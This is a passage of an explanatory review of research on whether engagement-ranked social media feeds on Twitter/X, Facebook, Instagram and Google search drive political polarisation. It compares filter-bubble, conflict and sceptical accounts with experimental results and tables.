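| Anger expressed in political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger readers felt after political tweets | 0.37 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | 0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | 0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

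All of these differences were statistically significant, and Milli and colleagues had registered the outcomes in advance. As the last row shows, users wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, even though Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. This counts against the idea that the ranking simply gives people the politics they want.

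The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. This exploratory version contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but nearly all the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two versions.

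The −0.17 in the table measures how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and such feelings may fade within the hour. The ranked feed also includes strangers' posts, which the chronological feed does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Both problems could exaggerate that effect. The comparison could also understate it if writers have learned that hostile posts reach more people, because the chronological feed would then contain more hostility too.

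### The values users hold and the values the feed promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked whether X promotes posts that express what its users care about. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, security and hedonism. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes these values as standards of good and bad that people apply across many situations. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements scored each post for the values it expressed.

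The researchers could then rank the 19 values by their importance to a user, and again by how strongly the "For You" feed promoted posts expressing them. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
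| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but among those accounts' posts, the feed tended to promote the ones that matched users' values less well. Across all users, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.15. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans.

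Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with but sometimes reply to object, and X gives replies a heavy weight. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total if every other action counted as a like. With the weights of August 2026, they would make up about 42 per cent.

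This explanation fits the correlations, but the researchers did not test it and write that future work must. Their data on likes and replies come from only 149 participants and 961 actions, which implies about 65 replies. A simpler possible explanation is that the feed favoured the same posts for everybody. It promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If most users rank care above tradition, such a feed would produce a negative correlation without using individuals' replies. A post that expresses unfamiliar values is also not necessarily hostile, since praise for tradition need not attack anyone.

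Better support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in August 2026. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. The month before, X had multiplied that prediction by 15 for friends' posts. In the worked example, this would lift the friend's post from 0.15 to 0.85, far above the taunt. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though this is one person's statement and not a published experiment.

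News coverage has sometimes overstated the study's findings. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data show this at most for Democrats' replies, which were a small share of users' actions.

None of these measurements shows that a hostile feed leaves people lastingly more polarised. Some researchers have since tested this by reducing the number of hostile posts people see. Theorists have proposed that a hostile feed might have this effect by making people recoil from opposing views, overestimate how extreme their opponents are, or agree with their party on more and more issues.

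### Backlash against opposing views

Backlash means that an argument pushes people further from the position it supports. The best-known evidence of this on social media comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and offered a random part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, but the researchers did not reveal this in advance. Participants answered ten policy questions on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

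Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, or about 0.11 SD. Democrats who received it became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues estimated a much larger shift, 0.60 points, for Republicans who could answer every question about the account's posts. But only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer did so, about one in six, and the researchers calculated the larger figure by attributing the whole group's shift to them. Dividing 0.12 by one sixth gives about 0.7, so the larger figure is not separate evidence that closer reading caused more backlash.

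Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backlash in three experiments and did not find it. They gave people evidence or arguments about gun control (2,122 participants), the minimum wage (1,169, according to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) and capital punishment (686), then analysed supporters and opponents separately. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it preferred a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video on each side.

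The capital punishment experiment was a new version of the 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper that inspired the biased readers in Dandekar and colleagues' model. This time, people on both sides moved towards the evidence on whether executions deter crime. This weakens the claim that even a balanced feed would polarise its readers.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a minority who moved the other way. If some people had done so while others were persuaded, opinions should have become more spread out. They found no such increase in spread for gun control or capital punishment. They found some sign of one for the minimum wage, but opinions would also spread out if everyone moved in the expected direction and some moved further than others.

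The two sets of results may both be right, because a month of messages from rival politicians differs from a short argument in a survey. Bail and colleagues could not tell what caused the Republicans' shift, and suggest that the extra politics or a dislike of elites might have caused it, rather than the opposing views. Their account also chose messages at random, so it did not imitate a feed that selects the most provocative ones. Other field experiments give evidence against backlash. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes one in which people who saw news from opposing outlets on Facebook for two months became less affectively polarised. The three-month Facebook experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* also showed users more posts from the other side and found no measurable backlash.

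Backlash in policy opinions therefore looks uncommon, and the conflict account is stronger if it doesn't depend on backlash. Guess and Coppock measured people's opinions about guns and wages, not their feelings about people who disagreed. A reader could accept an opponent's point but like the opponent less because of how they made it.

### Overestimating how hostile opponents are

A ranked feed could also mislead people who reason sensibly from what they see. Suppose supporters of the rival party write 100 posts, 10 of them hostile, and the feed shows the 10 posts most likely to draw a reply, including 6 hostile ones. Even an unprejudiced reader who doesn't know how the feed chose these posts could take them as typical and conclude that 60 per cent of the other side's posts are hostile, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

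Readers may also overestimate the outrage behind individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), William Brady and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and asked others to judge the writers' outrage from the text. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In further experiments, this error led people to believe that whole groups were more hostile and more extreme. It can add to the effect of the feed, which selects the angriest tweets, because readers then think the writers were angrier than they were.

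Misperceiving opponents as extreme increases affective polarisation only if it makes people dislike them more. Milli and colleagues measured readers' feelings after each tweet but did not ask them to estimate how many opponents agreed with it, so their experiment can't show whether mistaken estimates caused the worse feelings.

### Sorting many disputes along one party line

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam uses a simulation to argue that digital media polarise people by bringing them into contact with others outside their local surroundings. Polarisation here means that many separate disagreements come to fall along the same party line. Törnberg's explanation does not depend on backlash or error.

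For example, two towns of equal size might each be half Red and half Blue by party, with hunting popular in the northern town and unpopular in the southern one. People pick up the habits of those they spend time with. As long as they mix with their neighbours, whether they hunt depends on where they live. If they start mixing online with members of their own party from both towns, hunting may come to depend on party instead.

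| Share who hunt | North, Red | North, Blue | South, Red | South, Blue | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mix with neighbours | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| People mix with their party | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Half of the population hunts in both cases, so hunting has become neither more nor less popular overall. Everyone has become more like the people they talk to. Yet the parties, which did not differ before, are now 60 points apart on hunting. If the same thing happens with cars, sports and food, party members will have less and less in common with their opponents.

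Törnberg connects this to dislike through the sociologist Lewis Coser's 1950s work on social conflict. When disagreements cut across one another, two people who vote differently may still support the same football team, so they are sometimes on the same side. The university's press release, reprinted in India Education Diary as *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. When the disagreements line up, no such ties remain to soften the conflict. Törnberg cited face masks as an issue that became an intense conflict but was not one originally, in an interview with Hendrix (2022) published as *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division*.

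The simulation shows that this process could happen, but not that it has. It models whom people meet rather than how a company ranks posts, so a national discussion board that shows posts in chronological order could have the same effect. Ranking contributes by showing people strangers' posts from across the network and, as Törnberg told Hendrix, by highlighting the most conflictual disagreements. If he is right, an experiment that changes one person's feed for a few weeks would miss most of the effect, because that person's friends, party and news would remain as sorted as before. The theory is therefore hard to refute with the experiments researchers usually run.

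### Where the two accounts conflict and where both could hold

The accounts differ most in the remedies they imply. If isolation causes polarisation, a platform should show people more posts from the other side, but if hostile contact causes it, that change could do harm unless the platform also chose more civil posts. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review of the psychological research, concludes that meeting opponents tends to moderate people's views offline but apparently not online.

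Making a feed less hostile may also make it more of an echo chamber. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became calmer largely because it dropped posts from opponents. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, told 404 Media that feeds built around users' values could likewise become "value echo chambers". Milli and colleagues avoided this trade-off in a variant of their re-ranking that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

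In other respects the accounts are compatible. *Like-minded sources on Facebook* reports that most of what Americans saw on Facebook in 2020 came from like-minded sources, but the smaller share from opponents could still have been their most provocative posts. A single post can also fit both accounts. When a user's ally shares a rival politician's outrageous remark and adds an insult, the user hears from their own side and sees the other side at its worst.

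Conflict may also help to build echo chambers. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers had automated accounts follow users who had shared posts from the left-leaning channel MSNBC or the right-leaning Fox News. They randomly assigned whether each account appeared to share the user's politics, oppose them or have none. They concluded that users help to divide the network by party when they block accounts from the other side. A user who tires of arguing and blocks the people responsible will have a more peaceful feed with fewer opponents in it.

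## The view that algorithms matter little beside users' own choices and society

Sceptics think the filter-bubble and conflict accounts both overstate the influence of algorithms. In their view, partisans would find partisan content under almost any ranking, and the causes of polarisation lie largely outside the feed. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make this case in a review of the research, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They accept that algorithms shape what people see, but dispute the size of the effect. They argue that on average these systems nudge users towards more moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to people who have looked for it.

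### What Google showed and what people clicked

To compare users' choices with the system's, researchers need a record of both what appeared on the screen and what people clicked. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected both for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google results pages. It collected 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited.

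They scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats did to 1 if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican's score and the average strong Democrat's.

| Partisan gap in | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

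In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as wide as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what people visited was about as wide as that between Fox News and Breitbart. The small differences in search results came largely from participants' search terms, ages and other characteristics. Google may also mix audiences, since *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that people who reached a news site through Google Search were more politically varied than those who got there in other ways.

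These results about search engines apply less well to feeds, which show users posts they did not search for. Robertson and colleagues also collected data only from desktop computers, and they scored whole sites, so they would miss differences between articles in the same newspaper.

Another way to find out what people want is to let them adjust the recommender. If it pushes them further than they wish to go, we would expect them to turn it back. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tried this with 102 Americans in late 2021. All participants voted 30 news articles up or down. Half also had sliders that showed how the system's recommendations leaned on each of eleven topics and let them change that lean. The articles had ratings from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative), and the researchers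 measured extremity as the average distance from 0.

Among the third of participants whose recommendations were most extreme at the start, those with sliders lowered the extremity by 0.40, while it changed very little for those without. But in the least extreme third, people with sliders raised it by 0.15. Many users seem to prefer some partisanship, though not the maximum. Recommendations also became less varied by almost the same amount with and without sliders, so control did not lead people to ask for a wider range of views. These results are tentative because each third contained only about 17 people with sliders and 17 without, and none of the differences between the two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

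The best reply is that past recommendations may have shaped the choices people make now. Suppose YouTube recommends a channel once, and the viewer subscribes and watches 99 more of its videos from the subscription page. Only one of those 100 views would be logged as coming from a recommendation, even if the viewer would never have found the channel without it. Similarly, a person who types in Breitbart's address counts as having chosen it, even if they first came across the site on Facebook. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback loops make it hard to separate demand from the effect of algorithms. The same problem affects the finding that YouTube bots watched less partisan content than real people, because the bots started from viewing histories that YouTube's recommendations had helped to create.

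Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people want. Milli and colleagues found that users wanted the political tweets selected by Twitter's ranking less than those in the chronological feed. Robertson and colleagues' results are good evidence that Google did not show supporters of the two parties wholly different news, but they cannot explain why those supporters wanted different news.

### How few people see extreme content

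Budak and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates exposure to false and extremist content by quoting large totals without saying what share of the whole they represent. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up only 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in the news feed. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but in one study that Budak and colleagues review, untrustworthy sites made up 5.9 per cent of visits to news sites around the 2016 election.

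Most of this exposure also falls on a small number of people, as their figures show.

| Content | Heaviest users | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Links to dubious sites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 80% |
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

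On YouTube, the average person in the heavy group saw nearly 60 times as much extremist content as the average person outside it. An overall average therefore overstates what a typical user sees.

The YouTube viewing records showed that these heavy users often look for the material themselves, and only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research and one of Budak's co-authors, said it was "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

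However, low exposure to extremist content is weak evidence against the conflict account. Budak and colleagues limit their review to false and extremist content, and explicitly exclude divisive content and its effect on polarisation. Engagement ranking may favour divisive posts that need not be false or extremist, such as a senator sneering at the other party.

A small minority can also affect everyone else. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, the most extreme participants pushed extreme articles up the list that others saw. Budak and colleagues add that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than the original posts reached. They also cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and want platforms to be accountable for what happens at the fringes, where exposure is highest.

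Harm concentrated among a few users barely changes an average. If 1 per cent of users became more extreme by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.01 SD, too little for most experiments to detect. On a platform with 200 million users, that 1 per cent would still be two million people. The concentration figures make it unlikely that extremist content has directly radicalised the general public, but they do not rule out serious harm from the few who see a lot of it.

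### Whether polarisation follows internet use

If the internet were the main cause of polarisation, one might expect the heaviest users to have polarised most. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, tested this by combining nine measures from a long-running national survey of American voters into one index. The measures included feelings towards the parties, consistency of opinion across issues, and voting for the same party in presidential and congressional elections. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.18 points overall, by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, and by 0.05 among adults under 40. Yet in 2012 less than 20 per cent of the older group used social media, compared with about 80 per cent of the younger group.

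The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), uses eight measures of polarisation and compares people over 65 with those aged 18 to 39. The pattern was the same, and it held when the economists added data from the 2016 election, according to Brown University (2017).

This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that Americans polarised because each of them spent more time on social media. It is weaker evidence about internet access, which grew about as much among the over-75s as among the young until 2008, and faster among the over-75s after that. Social media could also have polarised the young while something else, such as television, polarised the old. Or the effects of social media could have spread to people who never go online. In an essay on the study, Gentzkow suggested that this might happen if social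 media changed what television shows. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he and his co-authors argued that such spillovers would have to be quite large, relative to the direct effect, for the internet to be the main cause.

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by the same economists, combines 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies. The average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on the feeling thermometer in 1978, and 56.3 points above it in 2020. Affective polarisation rose faster in the United States than in any of the other countries, and it fell in six of them. The table gives the estimated change in points per decade.

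| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
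| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

The internet spread in all twelve countries, so sceptics take the falls in the first column as evidence that the internet cannot be the main cause. In an earlier draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the trends fitted causes more distinctive to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news. Their published conclusion is more cautious. They found no significant relationship between growth in online news use and growth in polarisation, but warn that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions. Growth in polarisation was most clearly associated with polarisation among political elites.

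The trends after 2000, when internet use was spreading, support the sceptics less well (last column). Affective polarisation rose in ten of the twelve countries, and the trend was higher than before 2000 in every country except Switzerland. But most of these estimates rest on only three to seven surveys per country, and only the American rise and the German fall are statistically significant.

Neither column can isolate the effect of one cause, because many things changed at once. Suppose online media added 2 points per decade in both the United States and Germany. If everything else added 3.6 points in the United States and subtracted 5.7 in Germany, the totals would be the 5.6 and −3.7 in the table. So the internet could have increased polarisation in Germany even though overall polarisation fell, if other forces reduced it by more.

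Other kinds of evidence also conflict. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, most studies link digital media to greater polarisation, including most of those designed to identify causes. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that people's affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations higher when they had used Twitter than when they had not, though this is a correlation. Budak and colleagues cite data tracking people over time, which suggest instead that people who are already polarised go on to use more of such media.

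### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experimenters can avoid the problem of competing national causes by paying a random group of users to stop using a platform. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, used the same method before the presidential election two years later. They worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, and studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of these users $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks.

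Both teams measured issue polarisation, the gap between the parties' opinions on policy, separately from affective polarisation. The table shows the effects of leaving Facebook.

| Outcome | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue polarisation | −0.10 SD (significant) | Close to zero |
| Affective polarisation | −0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Knowledge of recent news | Fell | −0.10 SD (significant) |

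The 2018 result is the best evidence here against the sceptics, because opinions moved closer together when people left Facebook. The 2020 experiment did not reproduce this result, although its Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than that of any earlier experiment of this kind. It ruled out an effect on issue polarisation of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because voters hear about politics everywhere during a presidential campaign, so leaving Facebook makes less difference, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

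The 2020 result for affective polarisation is less clear. The estimate was −0.031 SD, with a margin of error from −0.062 to almost exactly zero, and it lost significance only after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They describe the effect as close to zero, but also note that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the estimate is equal in size to about a year and a half of growth. The effect of leaving Instagram was almost the same, at −0.030 SD, and was also not significant.

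People who left Facebook in 2020 were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, but they were also less likely to believe some false stories, including the claim that voters had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. Their overall ability to tell true statements from misinformation rose by 0.042 SD, which was not significant after correction. Facebook therefore seems to have kept people better informed about the news, but it may also have exposed some of them to falsehoods they came to believe.

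Budak and colleagues cite an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who left Facebook came to view other ethnic groups less favourably.

All these experiments measure what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays. The person's friends still use Facebook, and politicians and newspapers still write for it, so any effect that works through them remains. The 2020 results also apply only to people who would give up their account for $150. Leaving removes friends' posts, news and groups along with the ranking, so the effects of a polarising ranking and moderating news could cancel out.

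### What sceptics expect when only the ranking changes

If the sceptics are right, changing a feed's ranking would change what people see much more than what they think. Users would still follow the same accounts, pick out the posts they like, and visit their favourite sites directly. Any effect on opinions would be concentrated among a few heavy users and would barely show in the average. Budak and colleagues point out that a three-month switch to a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

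The deactivation experiments suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of ranking. If five weeks without Facebook lowers affective polarisation by at most 0.06 SD, then changing only the order of posts for a similar time should lower it by less, unless another part of Facebook had been offsetting the ranking's effect. On the reinforcement account, less personalised ranking should narrow the gap between the parties' opinions, and on the conflict account, less hostile ranking should make opponents like each other more. Sceptics expect both effects to be no larger than a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A larger shift among ordinary users would be evidence against the sceptics' view, especially if it lasted after the old ranking returned, because the feed would then have changed what people wanted or believed rather than merely catering to it.

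## What happens to attitudes when a feed algorithm is switched off or on

The largest tests of the sceptics' prediction took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Academics working with Meta altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers from 24 September to 23 December. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. In 2023 another team ran a smaller experiment on X without the company's help. This team also turned the algorithm *on* for people who had been using a chronological feed, and found a change in opinion that the Meta experiments did not find.

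### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either keep the platform's usual ranking or see the newest posts first.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Kelly reports in *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests* that they saw 15.2 per cent more political content and 68.8 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, fewer slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other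 key attitudes.

The chronological feed showed people more posts from mixed sources and less incivility, but these changes did not have the effects that the reinforcement and conflict accounts predict. The feed also showed more political content and more untrustworthy material, which could have had the opposite effect, and people spent less time looking at it, so several real effects could have cancelled out.

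In a companion experiment, the same researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan stories. Their political attitudes did not measurably change either, but they knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led both experiments, explained to Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

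### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

In the second main experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook's software estimated whether each user leaned liberal or conservative, and classified pages and groups by their audiences' leanings. For a random half of the users, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the user's leaning. They chose the strongest reduction that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

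| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| The other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

With the altered feed, posts from the user's own side fell from 143 to 92 on a typical day. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did. Uncivil posts fell slightly, from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. When people with the altered feed saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than people with the usual feed. This fits the sceptics' view that users keep looking for agreeable content when the ranking offers less of it.

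Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They surveyed people in November and December, while the altered feeds were still running. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was a non-significant increase of 0.056 SD, whereas the reinforcement account predicts a decrease. The researchers could rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. They also tested subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after correction.

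This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for up to three months does little to reduce polarisation. It is weaker evidence about political content in particular. The researchers classified sources, not posts, and only 6.9 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political. Much of the experiment therefore consisted of replacing one friend's holiday photos with another's. (The small political share also puts the effect of the chronological feed in perspective. For the median user, 15.2 per cent more political content would mean about one extra political post in every hundred.)

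For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content. They acknowledge that adding more might raise polarisation by more than removing some lowers it. Their participants had already been using Facebook before the experiment, so their opinions already reflected any lasting effect of earlier use. The researchers found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but they did not study new users.

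### Meta's emergency changes during the experiments

An experiment like this compares the altered feed with the usual one, so its results depend on what the usual feed was. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these "break-glass" changes. They presented the rise in untrustworthy content under the chronological feed as an effect of removing the algorithm, and some readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

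Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data on how often people saw links to more than a thousand news sites. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of these views was about 24 per cent lower than before. The first seven weeks of that period were also the last seven weeks of the 13-week experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the amount of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed during the experiment is set at 100, the chronological feed had about 169. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24 per cent throughout, the ordinary ranking would have produced about 132 (100 / 0.76). The ranked feed would then have contained 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41 per cent less. The calculation is only illustrative because it combines two different definitions of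 untrustworthy content. The 24 per cent also comes from comparing one period with another, and other things changed at the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than estimated.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not extend the results to other rankings. They stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had also acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had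 not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

The reply is right that the comparison is statistically fair, because users were still randomly assigned to feeds and both groups lived through the same election. But the objection limits what the null results on attitudes can show. If Facebook's everyday ranking was more divisive than its emergency ranking, an experiment that mostly tested the emergency version could have missed the harm. This is less of a problem for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because the share of like-minded posts in the usual feed stayed stable throughout, preserving the contrast they wanted to create. Bagchi and colleagues also raise a more general worry. Researchers register their plans in advance, but platforms do not have to disclose changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily make its feed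 look better.

### Turning X's algorithm on

X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so researchers can compare the two without the company's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues compared the feeds in the summer of 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought the company (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the active American users they surveyed, 76 per cent said they normally used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

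The study amounted to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half stayed on it and half switched to the ranked feed, and the difference between them shows the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed shows the effect of turning the algorithm off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

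| Outcome | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

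Turning the algorithm on significantly changed every outcome except the last, while turning it off changed none significantly. The combined index of policy and news attitudes includes every question on those subjects, which reduces the risk of singling out chance results. It rose by 0.12 SD, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th in conservatism.

That is several times larger than the few hundredths of a standard deviation that sceptics would expect. It is also a change in the direction of people's opinions, which is not the main subject of either the reinforcement account or the conflict account. The result for affective polarisation matched the sceptics' prediction. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD for turning the algorithm on, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people's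 feelings about the parties are too firmly set to change in a few weeks, but note that experiments in which researchers rerank posts by content can change them.

The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off is also unlikely to be due to chance. If turning it off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Given the p-value, a fall of more than about 0.03 SD is improbable.

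### Why turning it off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. The ranked feed shows posts from accounts that users don't follow, including those of conservative activists. Some users like what they see and follow those accounts. If they later go back to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow. Turning off the algorithm therefore does not remove the content that changed their minds.

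The raw survey answers fit this explanation. The table shows the percentages who gave each answer at the end of the experiment.
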